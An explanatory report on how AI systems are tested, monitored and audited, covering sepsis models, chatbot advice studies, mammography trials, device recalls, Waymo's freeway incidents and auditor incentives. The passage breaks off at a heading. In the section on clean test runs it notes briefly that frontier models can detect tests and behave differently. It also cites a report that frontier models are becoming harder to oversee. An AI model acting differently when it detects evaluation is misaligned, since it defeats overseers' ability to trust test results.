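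The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so at the 60% threshold the model caught only about 42% of all cases there.

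Wong and colleagues studied the model while doctors were using it, and their definition of sepsis relied partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could have helped the patient meet the definition, making the alert look correct. The researchers found no significant change in the number of recorded sepsis cases after the new version went live, which makes a large effect less likely. They did not examine whether the model reduced deaths.

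According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version, four years after the Michigan results.

### How many hospitals test on their own patients

Both Patel and colleagues and Wong and colleagues urge hospitals to test these tools locally. In 2023, 65% of US hospitals used predictive tools of this kind, according to *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), a summary of research by Paige Nong and colleagues. MedTech Dive reported that 61% of those hospitals had tested the tools for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias.

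The figures were higher in the next year's round of the same survey, which the American Hospital Association runs. In 2024, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy on local data, and 57% had tested them for bias. Including hospitals that had tested only a few models raises the figures to 82% and 74%. Only 41% of independent hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger group.

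The hospitals reported this testing themselves, and "tested" could mean anything from a quick comparison to a long silent trial. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, and that generative AI had overtaken it at 77%. Generative tools, such as those that write notes or answer patients' questions, are harder to test because there is often no single right answer to compare their output with.

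### Chatbots tested alone and with people

Many people ask chatbots for medical advice, and developers often point to the models' high scores on medical exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these scores predict how well chatbots help ordinary people. Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of everyday medical situations and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each situation.

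The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. People in the fourth group could use any source they normally would, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website. Participants read a description, decided what to do and named the conditions they had considered.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
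|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better at choosing a response than those without one, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Many people also failed to pick out the right suggestion when they got one. The chatbots mentioned about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, so people had to choose between them without medical training.

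Two common testing methods did not predict how well people did with the models' help. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and the scores had almost no relation to people's results. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which situations real people would find difficult.

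The study has two important limits. Its participants were not ill, and a frightened person might describe symptoms more carefully or less so. It also ran from August to October 2024, and far more capable models have since replaced the ones it tested. A newer chatbot may ask better questions and do much better. The finding about methods is harder to dismiss, because showing that people now get more help would take another experiment with people, not just a higher exam score or a better result with simulated patients.

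### A randomised trial in breast screening

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to receive care with or without the tool. In a large trial the two groups are alike in other respects, so a difference in their results is probably due to the tool and how staff use it. Earlier stages of testing cannot show this effect because they have no comparable group treated without the tool.

The MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

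*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Radiologists may have missed these cancers at screening, or the cancers may have grown quickly afterwards.

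There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the group screened with AI and 1.76 in the group screened without it, or 12% fewer with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed, but the difference may be due to chance. The improvement in sensitivity was clearer, as screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

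AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Screening in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

This is much stronger evidence than a score on stored images, which is often all that US regulators require for software of this kind. It covers the software as radiologists used it, including any errors they made by trusting it too much. The users were also specialists following a fixed procedure, unlike the people in the chatbot study, who had to work out what to ask and what to believe.

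But the result comes from one country's screening programme and one version of one product. A screening service with less experienced radiologists might do worse. The trial also took almost five years from the first participant to the main result, and the developer kept updating the product, Transpara, during that time. The trial used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares this with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It appears to be an improvement, but a clinic that buys it will be using software that the trial did not test.

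Randomised trials are expensive, so few tools go through one. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found that 70 of 86 trials of AI in medical practice reported a positive main result. The share of all AI tools that help patients is probably lower, because researchers tend to choose promising tools for trials and failed trials are less likely to be published.

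### What a clean run of tests can show

Some failures are so rare or so serious that assessors hope to see none during testing. Even if a tool passes all *n* tests, its true failure rate could still be above zero, and a simple calculation shows how high it could be.

If the tool fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes one test is 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

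(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the upper bound is:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tool could therefore still fail up to once in 1,000 uses. At that rate, a tool used 100 times a year would fail about once in ten years, and a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. Lowering this upper limit to one in a million would require three million tests without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise it to about one in 630.

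The rule assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. This assumption fails when tests resemble each other. An assessor might write 300 questions and reword each one ten times to reach 3,000. If the chatbot always handles all ten wordings of a question in the same way, the 3,000 tests count as only 300, and the bound is 1 in 100. In practice the effective number of tests usually lies between 300 and 3,000, because a chatbot sometimes responds differently to similar wordings. Bean and colleagues found two people who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

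Tests that look different can also pass or fail together because of a shared cause. All the held-out images in Toronto had the same file format, so testing more of them could not have revealed the fault. Similarly, if a developer fixes each failure and reruns the same tests, a clean result shows that the fixes worked on those tests, but not that the tool would pass new ones.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use and that the assessor notices every failure. If the tests leave out children, the bound does not apply to them. Frontier models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

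### An assurance case for the pneumonia tool

No single stage of testing can support a decision to use a tool, so an organisation has to combine several kinds of evidence. An assurance case sets out how the evidence fits together. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims that somebody can check, gives evidence for each, and explains why the main claim follows if the smaller ones are true.

The hospital in the earlier example could build a short case for its pneumonia tool. After its own test showed that the tool did badly on bedside X-rays, the hospital might use the tool only for adults who can stand. The case's main claim would be that the tool is acceptable for deciding which upright chest X-rays of adults the hospital's radiologists read first.

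The argument is that the tool only changes the order in which radiologists read the films. If the tool misses a case, a radiologist will still see the film, so the diagnosis is delayed but not lost. This is acceptable if the tool rarely misses cases, the delay is short and radiologists read the remaining films properly. All the evidence in the table is invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How it could break |
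|---|---|---|
| The tool flags at least 90% of pneumonia cases on these films | It flagged 372 of 400 cases in a silent trial (95% confidence interval: about 90% to 95%) | The developer updates the software after the trial |
| The tool receives only upright films of adults | The hospital's filter blocked every other film during the silent trial | Staff label a bedside film wrongly |
| A radiologist reads every unflagged film within 24 hours | Records from a limited live trial in June | In winter there are more films, and false alerts fill the front of the queue |
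| Radiologists read unflagged films as carefully as before | A second reader found no more missed cases than usual in a sample | Radiologists come to trust the tool and start to skim |

The table makes the case easier to criticise. The first two claims depend on the same silent trial, so a fault in that trial would undermine both. The evidence for the last two comes from a short period when staff knew they were being watched. The hospital would need monitoring to learn whether those claims remain true as conditions change.

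The argument could also fail even if all the evidence is sound. It assumes that a 24-hour delay does little harm, but a patient with severe pneumonia may need treatment within hours. False alerts make the delay worse. In the worked example where 2% of patients are ill, the tool misses two ill patients, who then wait behind the 116 it flags. The hospital could tell doctors to mark urgent films themselves, whatever the tool's score. But test results cannot determine whether faster treatment for most patients justifies slower treatment for a few, so somebody still has to decide that.

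*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) that first ran a chest X-ray tool in shadow mode. The team used the results to choose the tool's settings and to prepare a safety case under DCB0160, an NHS standard for managing the clinical risks of health software.

### What would settle the question

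The most useful evidence would be predictions that developers publish before their tools go into use. For each hospital, a developer would state the sensitivity and the share of correct alerts it expects. Independent researchers would later measure both figures in the same way, including at hospitals that had stopped using the tool. Patel and colleagues compared such figures after the fact, but only for one company's products, and they could include only tools that someone had chosen to study.

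With data from enough tools, researchers could see which stage of testing best predicts performance in use. If results in silent trials were usually within a few percentage points of results in use, a hospital could reasonably rely on a silent trial of a few months for a tool with a narrow purpose. If the gap were often as large as it was for Epic's first sepsis model, a good test result would justify only a cautious launch.

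For chatbots, researchers could repeat the experiment by Bean and colleagues with current models and people who are seeking care for a real illness. They would need to include many models and record each one's exam scores and results with simulated patients beforehand. If the models that did best on those tests also gave people the most help, developers could test each new version without recruiting hundreds of people. Otherwise they would have to keep testing with people, and a randomised trial as slow as MASAI would be out of date before it finished.

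## Can monitoring find failures in time to act?

Monitoring works if a failure soon shows up in the data and somebody can then correct or withdraw the system before it does much more harm. A driverless car that enters a closed lane leaves a record within seconds, and its owner can take the whole fleet off that road the same day. Software that wrongly rejects job applicants may leave no trace of its mistakes. Most systems fall between these two, and how soon anyone notices a failure depends on what the organisation measures.

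### What to measure

A hospital using the pneumonia tool can track five things. The first is the inputs, which it can check as they arrive, for instance by counting films by scanner, patient's age and file format. Counting file formats would have exposed the fault in the Toronto kidney model on the first day.

Outputs are nearly as quick to check. The Toronto model marked every kidney as needing surgery, so anyone counting its results would have seen that something was wrong, even without knowing any of the diagnoses. But a change in inputs or outputs can also be harmless. For example, the pneumonia tool should flag more films in winter, because more patients have pneumonia then.

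A rise in human overrides, where radiologists reject the tool's result, suggests that the tool is making more errors. A fall is harder to interpret, because the tool may have improved or the radiologists may have stopped checking its results.

Outcomes are the most direct measure. The hospital compares the tool's flags with the final diagnoses, which may take weeks to arrive. Incidents, the fifth measure, are reports of harm or near misses from staff and patients. They can reveal failures that nobody thought to count, but only if someone notices and reports them.

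These measures detect different kinds of drift. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines the first two below. The other two matter just as much in a hospital.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Example for the pneumonia tool |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The hospital opens a ward for older people, and the tool receives many more films of frail patients |
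| Concept drift | What an input says about the outcome | A new virus causes pneumonia with faint patches that the tool learned to treat as harmless |
| Change in prevalence | The share of patients who are ill | Pneumonia becomes rarer in summer, so a larger share of alerts are false |
| Change in use | What people do with the output | Doctors start sending films to the tool that it was never meant to read |

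Checks on inputs can detect covariate shift within days. They may miss concept drift altogether, because the films can look much the same even though what they indicate about the patient has changed. To detect concept drift, the hospital needs data on patient outcomes, or radiologists who still read the films closely enough to notice when they disagree with the system.

### The cumulative-sum method

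Error counts vary by chance, so the hospital has to decide when a rise is real. The cumulative-sum method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses from week to week:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here *x(t)* is the number of errors in week *t* and *m* is the normal number. The allowance *k* stops small chance rises from accumulating. *S* starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a month with few errors does not offset a later rise. The hospital raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold, *h*.

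Suppose the tool normally makes 10 errors a week and a software update raises this to 14. The hospital has set *k* at 2, half the rise it wants to catch, and *h* at 10. Each week adds 14 − 10 − 2 = 2 to the sum. Starting from 0, the sum first exceeds *h* in the sixth week, when it reaches 12, after 24 extra errors.

If the hospital learns outcomes four weeks late, it cannot count the sixth week's errors until the tenth. By then the tool has made 40 extra errors. A better formula would not help much, because most of the added delay comes from waiting for diagnoses. A quarterly retest, like the one in the AICPA and AIUC certification, could take longer to reveal the change.

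Lowering *h* gives the hospital an earlier alarm but also more false alarms. The last column below assumes that errors occur independently, at an average of 10 a week, and that nothing has gone wrong.

| Threshold *h* | Alarm after a steady rise to 14 errors a week | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Third week | About 24 weeks |
| 10 | Sixth week | About four years |
| 16 | Ninth week | More than 30 years |

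At one false alarm per tool every four years, a hospital that monitored 50 tools would get about one a month. If staff keep investigating alarms and finding nothing, they may start to ignore them. The right threshold depends on how much harm an extra error does and on the cost of an investigation. A hospital might accept taking six weeks to detect a failure in a tool that only sorts films. For a tool that sets drug doses, it might accept two false alarms a year to detect a failure three weeks sooner.

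The method is still much better than looking at each week separately. If the hospital raised an alarm only in weeks with 20 or more errors, false alarms would be about as rare as with *h* at 10, but the hospital would need 13 weeks on average to notice a rise to 14.

Any monitoring method is slow to detect a change when errors are few. A clinic where the tool makes one error a week would need far longer to tell a 40% rise from chance than a clinic with more errors. The developer could detect the rise sooner by combining data from many clinics, if they all record errors in the same way and agree to share the data.

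### Missing outcomes and warnings that work

The organisation never learns of some outcomes. If recruitment software begins to reject good applicants, the employer's records will look normal, because they cover only the people it hired. Babic and colleagues compare the problem to predicting crime, where the records contain arrests but not unsolved offences. They also describe doctors who ignore a tool they find useless. The doctors have no malfunction to report, so the regulator never hears of the problem.

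An organisation can recover some of the missing outcomes by spending extra time or money. An employer could interview a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random, and a hospital could ask a second radiologist to re-read a sample of unflagged films. A bank could lend small sums to a few randomly chosen applicants its model would refuse, and accept some losses in return for the information.

Chatbot providers often have no such sample, because few users come back to say that the advice was wrong. Frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

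A system can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 15 of those cases, so the records show sepsis in only 25 patients. The share of correct alerts appears to have fallen from 40% to 25%, which makes the model look worse than it is. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it may learn to rate such patients as low risk and stop flagging them. Alerts can also make a model look better than it is, which was a risk in the study of Epic's newer sepsis model.

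A hospital needs to know what happens without the model's warnings to separate the model's accuracy from the effect of those warnings. A silent trial, in which the model runs but staff don't see its warnings, shows this only for the period before launch. Withholding some warnings at random would keep the comparison up to date, though few hospitals would do this for a disease that kills quickly. They could instead introduce the tool one ward at a time and compare wards that have it with those still waiting, but only until every ward has it.

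### Recalls of AI medical devices

In the United States, a recall can be a correction, such as a software update, or a removal from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls.

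About 43% of the recalls occurred within 12 months of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate an earlier study reported for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA's review may be missing faults before sale, though the early recalls could also be a sign that monitoring finds faults fairly soon. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance.

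When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. A recall stays open until the FDA formally ends it, so some companies may already have corrected most of their devices. The study probably missed some faults, because it left out any that companies fixed through software updates they did not label as recalls, and it could follow devices cleared after 2022 for only a short time.

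Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied largely the same devices with a different method in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, a median of 458 days (about 15 months) after authorisation. Of the devices with a published clinical performance study, 2.6% were recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one. The link between clinical evidence and recall became much less certain when the researchers accounted for other differences between the devices.

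The most common problem recorded for the 43 recalled devices was how people used them, which affected 12 devices. Tests on stored images cannot expose such problems, which makes monitoring in use more important. Ren and colleagues also searched for warning signs in the FDA's database of adverse events and in manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the recalled devices. An outsider relying on these sources would have had no warning about those 22, though the companies may have had complaints or test results of their own.

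### Gaps in adverse-event reports

Medical device manufacturers in the US have to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Babic and colleagues examined 943 such reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. The two with the most reports were a microbe identification system and a blood glucose monitor, which may have had more users or manufacturers that were more diligent about reporting. The FDA's database does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate failure rates from the reports.

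None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% did not give its date. The number of reports was also a poor guide to the danger. Both reports classified as deaths described deaths that appeared unrelated to the device, while a remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, both of a failure to send an emergency alert.

*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2024) found something similar. Of 429 reports about devices that use AI, 108 described a problem that might have involved the AI, and another 148 contained too little information to tell whether it did.

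Better forms would still miss failures that are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. No single patient's result proves the device wrong, since an 80% chance allows for some patients to be well, so a system that collects reports one patient at a time will miss the error. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report quarterly on changes to training data, patients and conditions of use.

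Reports can also arrive too late to help. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* describes a study in *The BMJ* of more than 4.4 million reports about medical devices of all kinds. Manufacturers sent 13.6% after the 30-day deadline, and more than two-thirds of those late reports arrived over six months after the company learned of the event. In an editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), other researchers called for active surveillance, which would use data that hospitals already collect in routine care. This would suit AI devices because a regulator could compare thousands of predictions with later diagnoses.

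### Duties to monitor and advance approval of changes

The EU's AI Act moves towards active surveillance. Article 72 requires the developer of a high-risk system to write a monitoring plan, then collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Much of the data will come from deployers.

The developer must also report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. It generally has 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. Deployers must monitor the system as its instructions describe and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities.

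In practice these duties will start with the rest of the postponed rules for high-risk systems. EU law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to monitor their products. The duty will be new for recruitment software, but meeting it will not reveal how rejected applicants would have performed. A regulator could at least read the monitoring plan and object if the developer had no way to find out.

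A developer that detects drift may want to retrain its model. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application to the FDA, and patients may have to live with the fault in the meantime. Since the end of 2022, the law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes. The developer of the pneumonia tool might say that it will retrain the model on films from new kinds of scanner.
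2. A protocol for making and testing them. It might require 2,000 new films that played no part in training, and forbid release if sensitivity falls below 90%.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including the risk that better results on new scanners will mean worse results on old ones.

The approval covers the listed changes only if the developer follows the protocol. A change outside the plan, such as using the tool on children, needs a new review if it is significant.

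Updates are common for these products. *From model failure to system harm*, a review from September 2026, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices authorised by the FDA had received software-version updates. Advance approval shortens the time between finding a fault and fixing it, but the FDA has to approve the test before anyone knows what will go wrong. If the plan's test set has no films from patients like those for whom the new version fails, the update will pass, and the hospital will have to find the fault through its own monitoring.

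### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is better placed to monitor its system than most developers. Its cars record their own driving, and it owns the whole fleet, so it can change the software or close a road to its cars without waiting for customers to act. When an empty Waymo car met a flooded section of road on 20 April 2026, the company made operational changes the same day, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Manufacturers submit such reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

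Closed freeway lanes were a harder problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 cars entering construction zones. One drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began to review the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

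Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. On 16 June it began installing new software to help the cars recognise construction zones and slow down when they might be in one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles was particularly concerned about two events, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

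On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". After the order became public on 17 November, Waymo stopped freeway rides across the country, its second such pause of the year, but continued rides on city streets. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), the company had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The department has set no date for lifting the bar and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

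Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent fix on 30 November, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. The other followed a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that a car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

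Waymo's handling of school buses raises a similar doubt about its fixes. Through monitoring, the company learned that one of its cars had driven off before a school bus retracted its stop arm on 22 September 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. It updated the software late that year. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations came after it, Claims Journal reported. Federal agencies are separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

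Waymo's monitoring therefore found failures quickly, and in May the company acted within a day. Waymo was less successful at confirming that its repairs had worked. All 13 spring incidents happened on just three days, probably because several cars met the same closures. A period without incidents after an update is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, since the cars may not have met a similar closure again. In the autumn, at least 11 incidents occurred over almost six weeks before Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide, and it did so only after the regulator had acted.

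### What Waymo's own analysis can show

Waymo's main evidence of safety is a comparison with human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than would be expected of human drivers over the same distance.

Waymo counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault, and divides them by the miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. It then compares this rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. The estimate is based on police crash reports and traffic data, adjusted for where Waymo drives most and for human crashes that are never reported to the police.

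A company's own analysis can be good evidence if outsiders can check it. Waymo must report crashes to NHTSA and publishes much of its crash data, so it would struggle to hide many injuries. A modest error in the benchmark could not explain the difference either. If Waymo had overestimated the human crash rate by a third, its cars would still have had 76% fewer injury crashes. But Waymo chose the benchmark and the adjustments, and the comparison is not a randomised trial. Independent researchers should repeat the analysis with their own estimate of the human crash rate.

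The comparison is much weaker for deaths, which are rare for human drivers too. By the rule of three, even if the cars had no fatal crashes in 270 million miles, their true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is close to the overall American rate, so we could not conclude that the cars kill fewer people.

The average is also a poor measure of safety in unusual conditions. A car that drives at speed past road workers without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count, and the analysis ended three months before the autumn incidents began. Waymo's crash rate supports the view that its cars are much safer than human drivers overall, but they may still be too dangerous to drive near people working on a freeway, which is the risk California's regulator was acting on.

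## Does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?

An outside assessor can correct for a company's bias in judging its own system. But the company usually decides whom to hire, what to pay and whether to hire the same firm again, and each decision gives it some influence over the findings. The best evidence on how much this influence matters comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers compared their own pollution measurements with the auditors' reports.

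### How the conflict of interest works

If the developer of the recruitment software needs a bias audit, it can ask several firms how they would do the work and hire the one whose method looks least likely to find a problem. It can also leave awkward questions out of the contract. The assessor knows that a harsh report may cost it next year's fee, and that a reputation for leniency may attract other clients. If clients care only about passing, they will choose the cheapest assessor, and the easiest way for assessors to lower their prices is to test less.

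The developer's choice of assessor can distort the result even if every assessor is honest. Suppose the software is so poor that any competent firm would fail it 80% of the time, and the developer can get preliminary opinions from three firms. If the firms judge independently, all three would fail it about 51% of the time (0.8³). In the other 49% of cases, at least one firm would pass it, and the developer can hire that firm. Customers then see a favourable report from an honest assessor and never learn about the other opinions. Paying the assessor from public funds would not prevent this if the developer still chose the assessor.

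Assessors have some incentives to be strict. An assessor that files false reports risks its licence and its reputation, and a cautious buyer may pay more for a report from one known to be tough. A developer may also be the best judge of which assessor understands its technology. Theory alone cannot show which incentives are stronger.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, introduced a yearly audit for factories with high pollution potential. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to have technical qualifications, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors for inaccurate reports.

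But the factories chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a full audit of a typical textile factory cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. A random draw placed 233 under the new arrangement for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement made four changes:

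1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each factory, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. **Fixed pay from a common pool.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees whatever it reported, which covered the average cost of a full audit and left a small profit. The money came from funds raised for the study.
3. **Repeat checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but got no warning of a visit.
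4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat the checks at factories under the old arrangement. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

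The new arrangement reduced these false reports by 80%, to about 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors.

Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old arrangement, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

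This pattern matches the way the regulator used its powers. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a factory expected the regulator to act on them.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because it tested them as a package. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Without repeat checks, a factory could pay its auditor on the side for a good report. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would continue to win auditors work despite the checks. Assigning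 auditors at random would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the tests.

### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is much the same for an AI developer as for a textile factory. It also arises when assessors have to judge an uncertain future, as credit rating agencies do when they estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The study was not an experiment, but a credit rating is more like a judgement about AI risk than a water sample is.

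The repeat checks are the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, a second engineer could repeat a reading at the same outlet and compare it with a legal limit. A bias audit of recruitment software comes close, since a second assessor can repeat the calculations on the same records and software version. But if an assessor concludes that a frontier model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, no later measurement can confirm it. Two competent teams might disagree, and paying them to agree would only encourage both to give the conventional answer.

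Planting faults could partly solve this problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes what is being inspected and checks whether the inspector reports the change. A regulator could do the same with a copy of an AI model. This would test whether assessors find and report the kinds of faults researchers know how to plant, but not whether they would notice a new kind.

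Gujarat also had many auditors to assign, with 42 firms working in the first year. Few firms can assess a frontier model, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex fields might have to last longer than a year. The assessor could also grow close to the company during a longer assignment.

### New York City's bias audits

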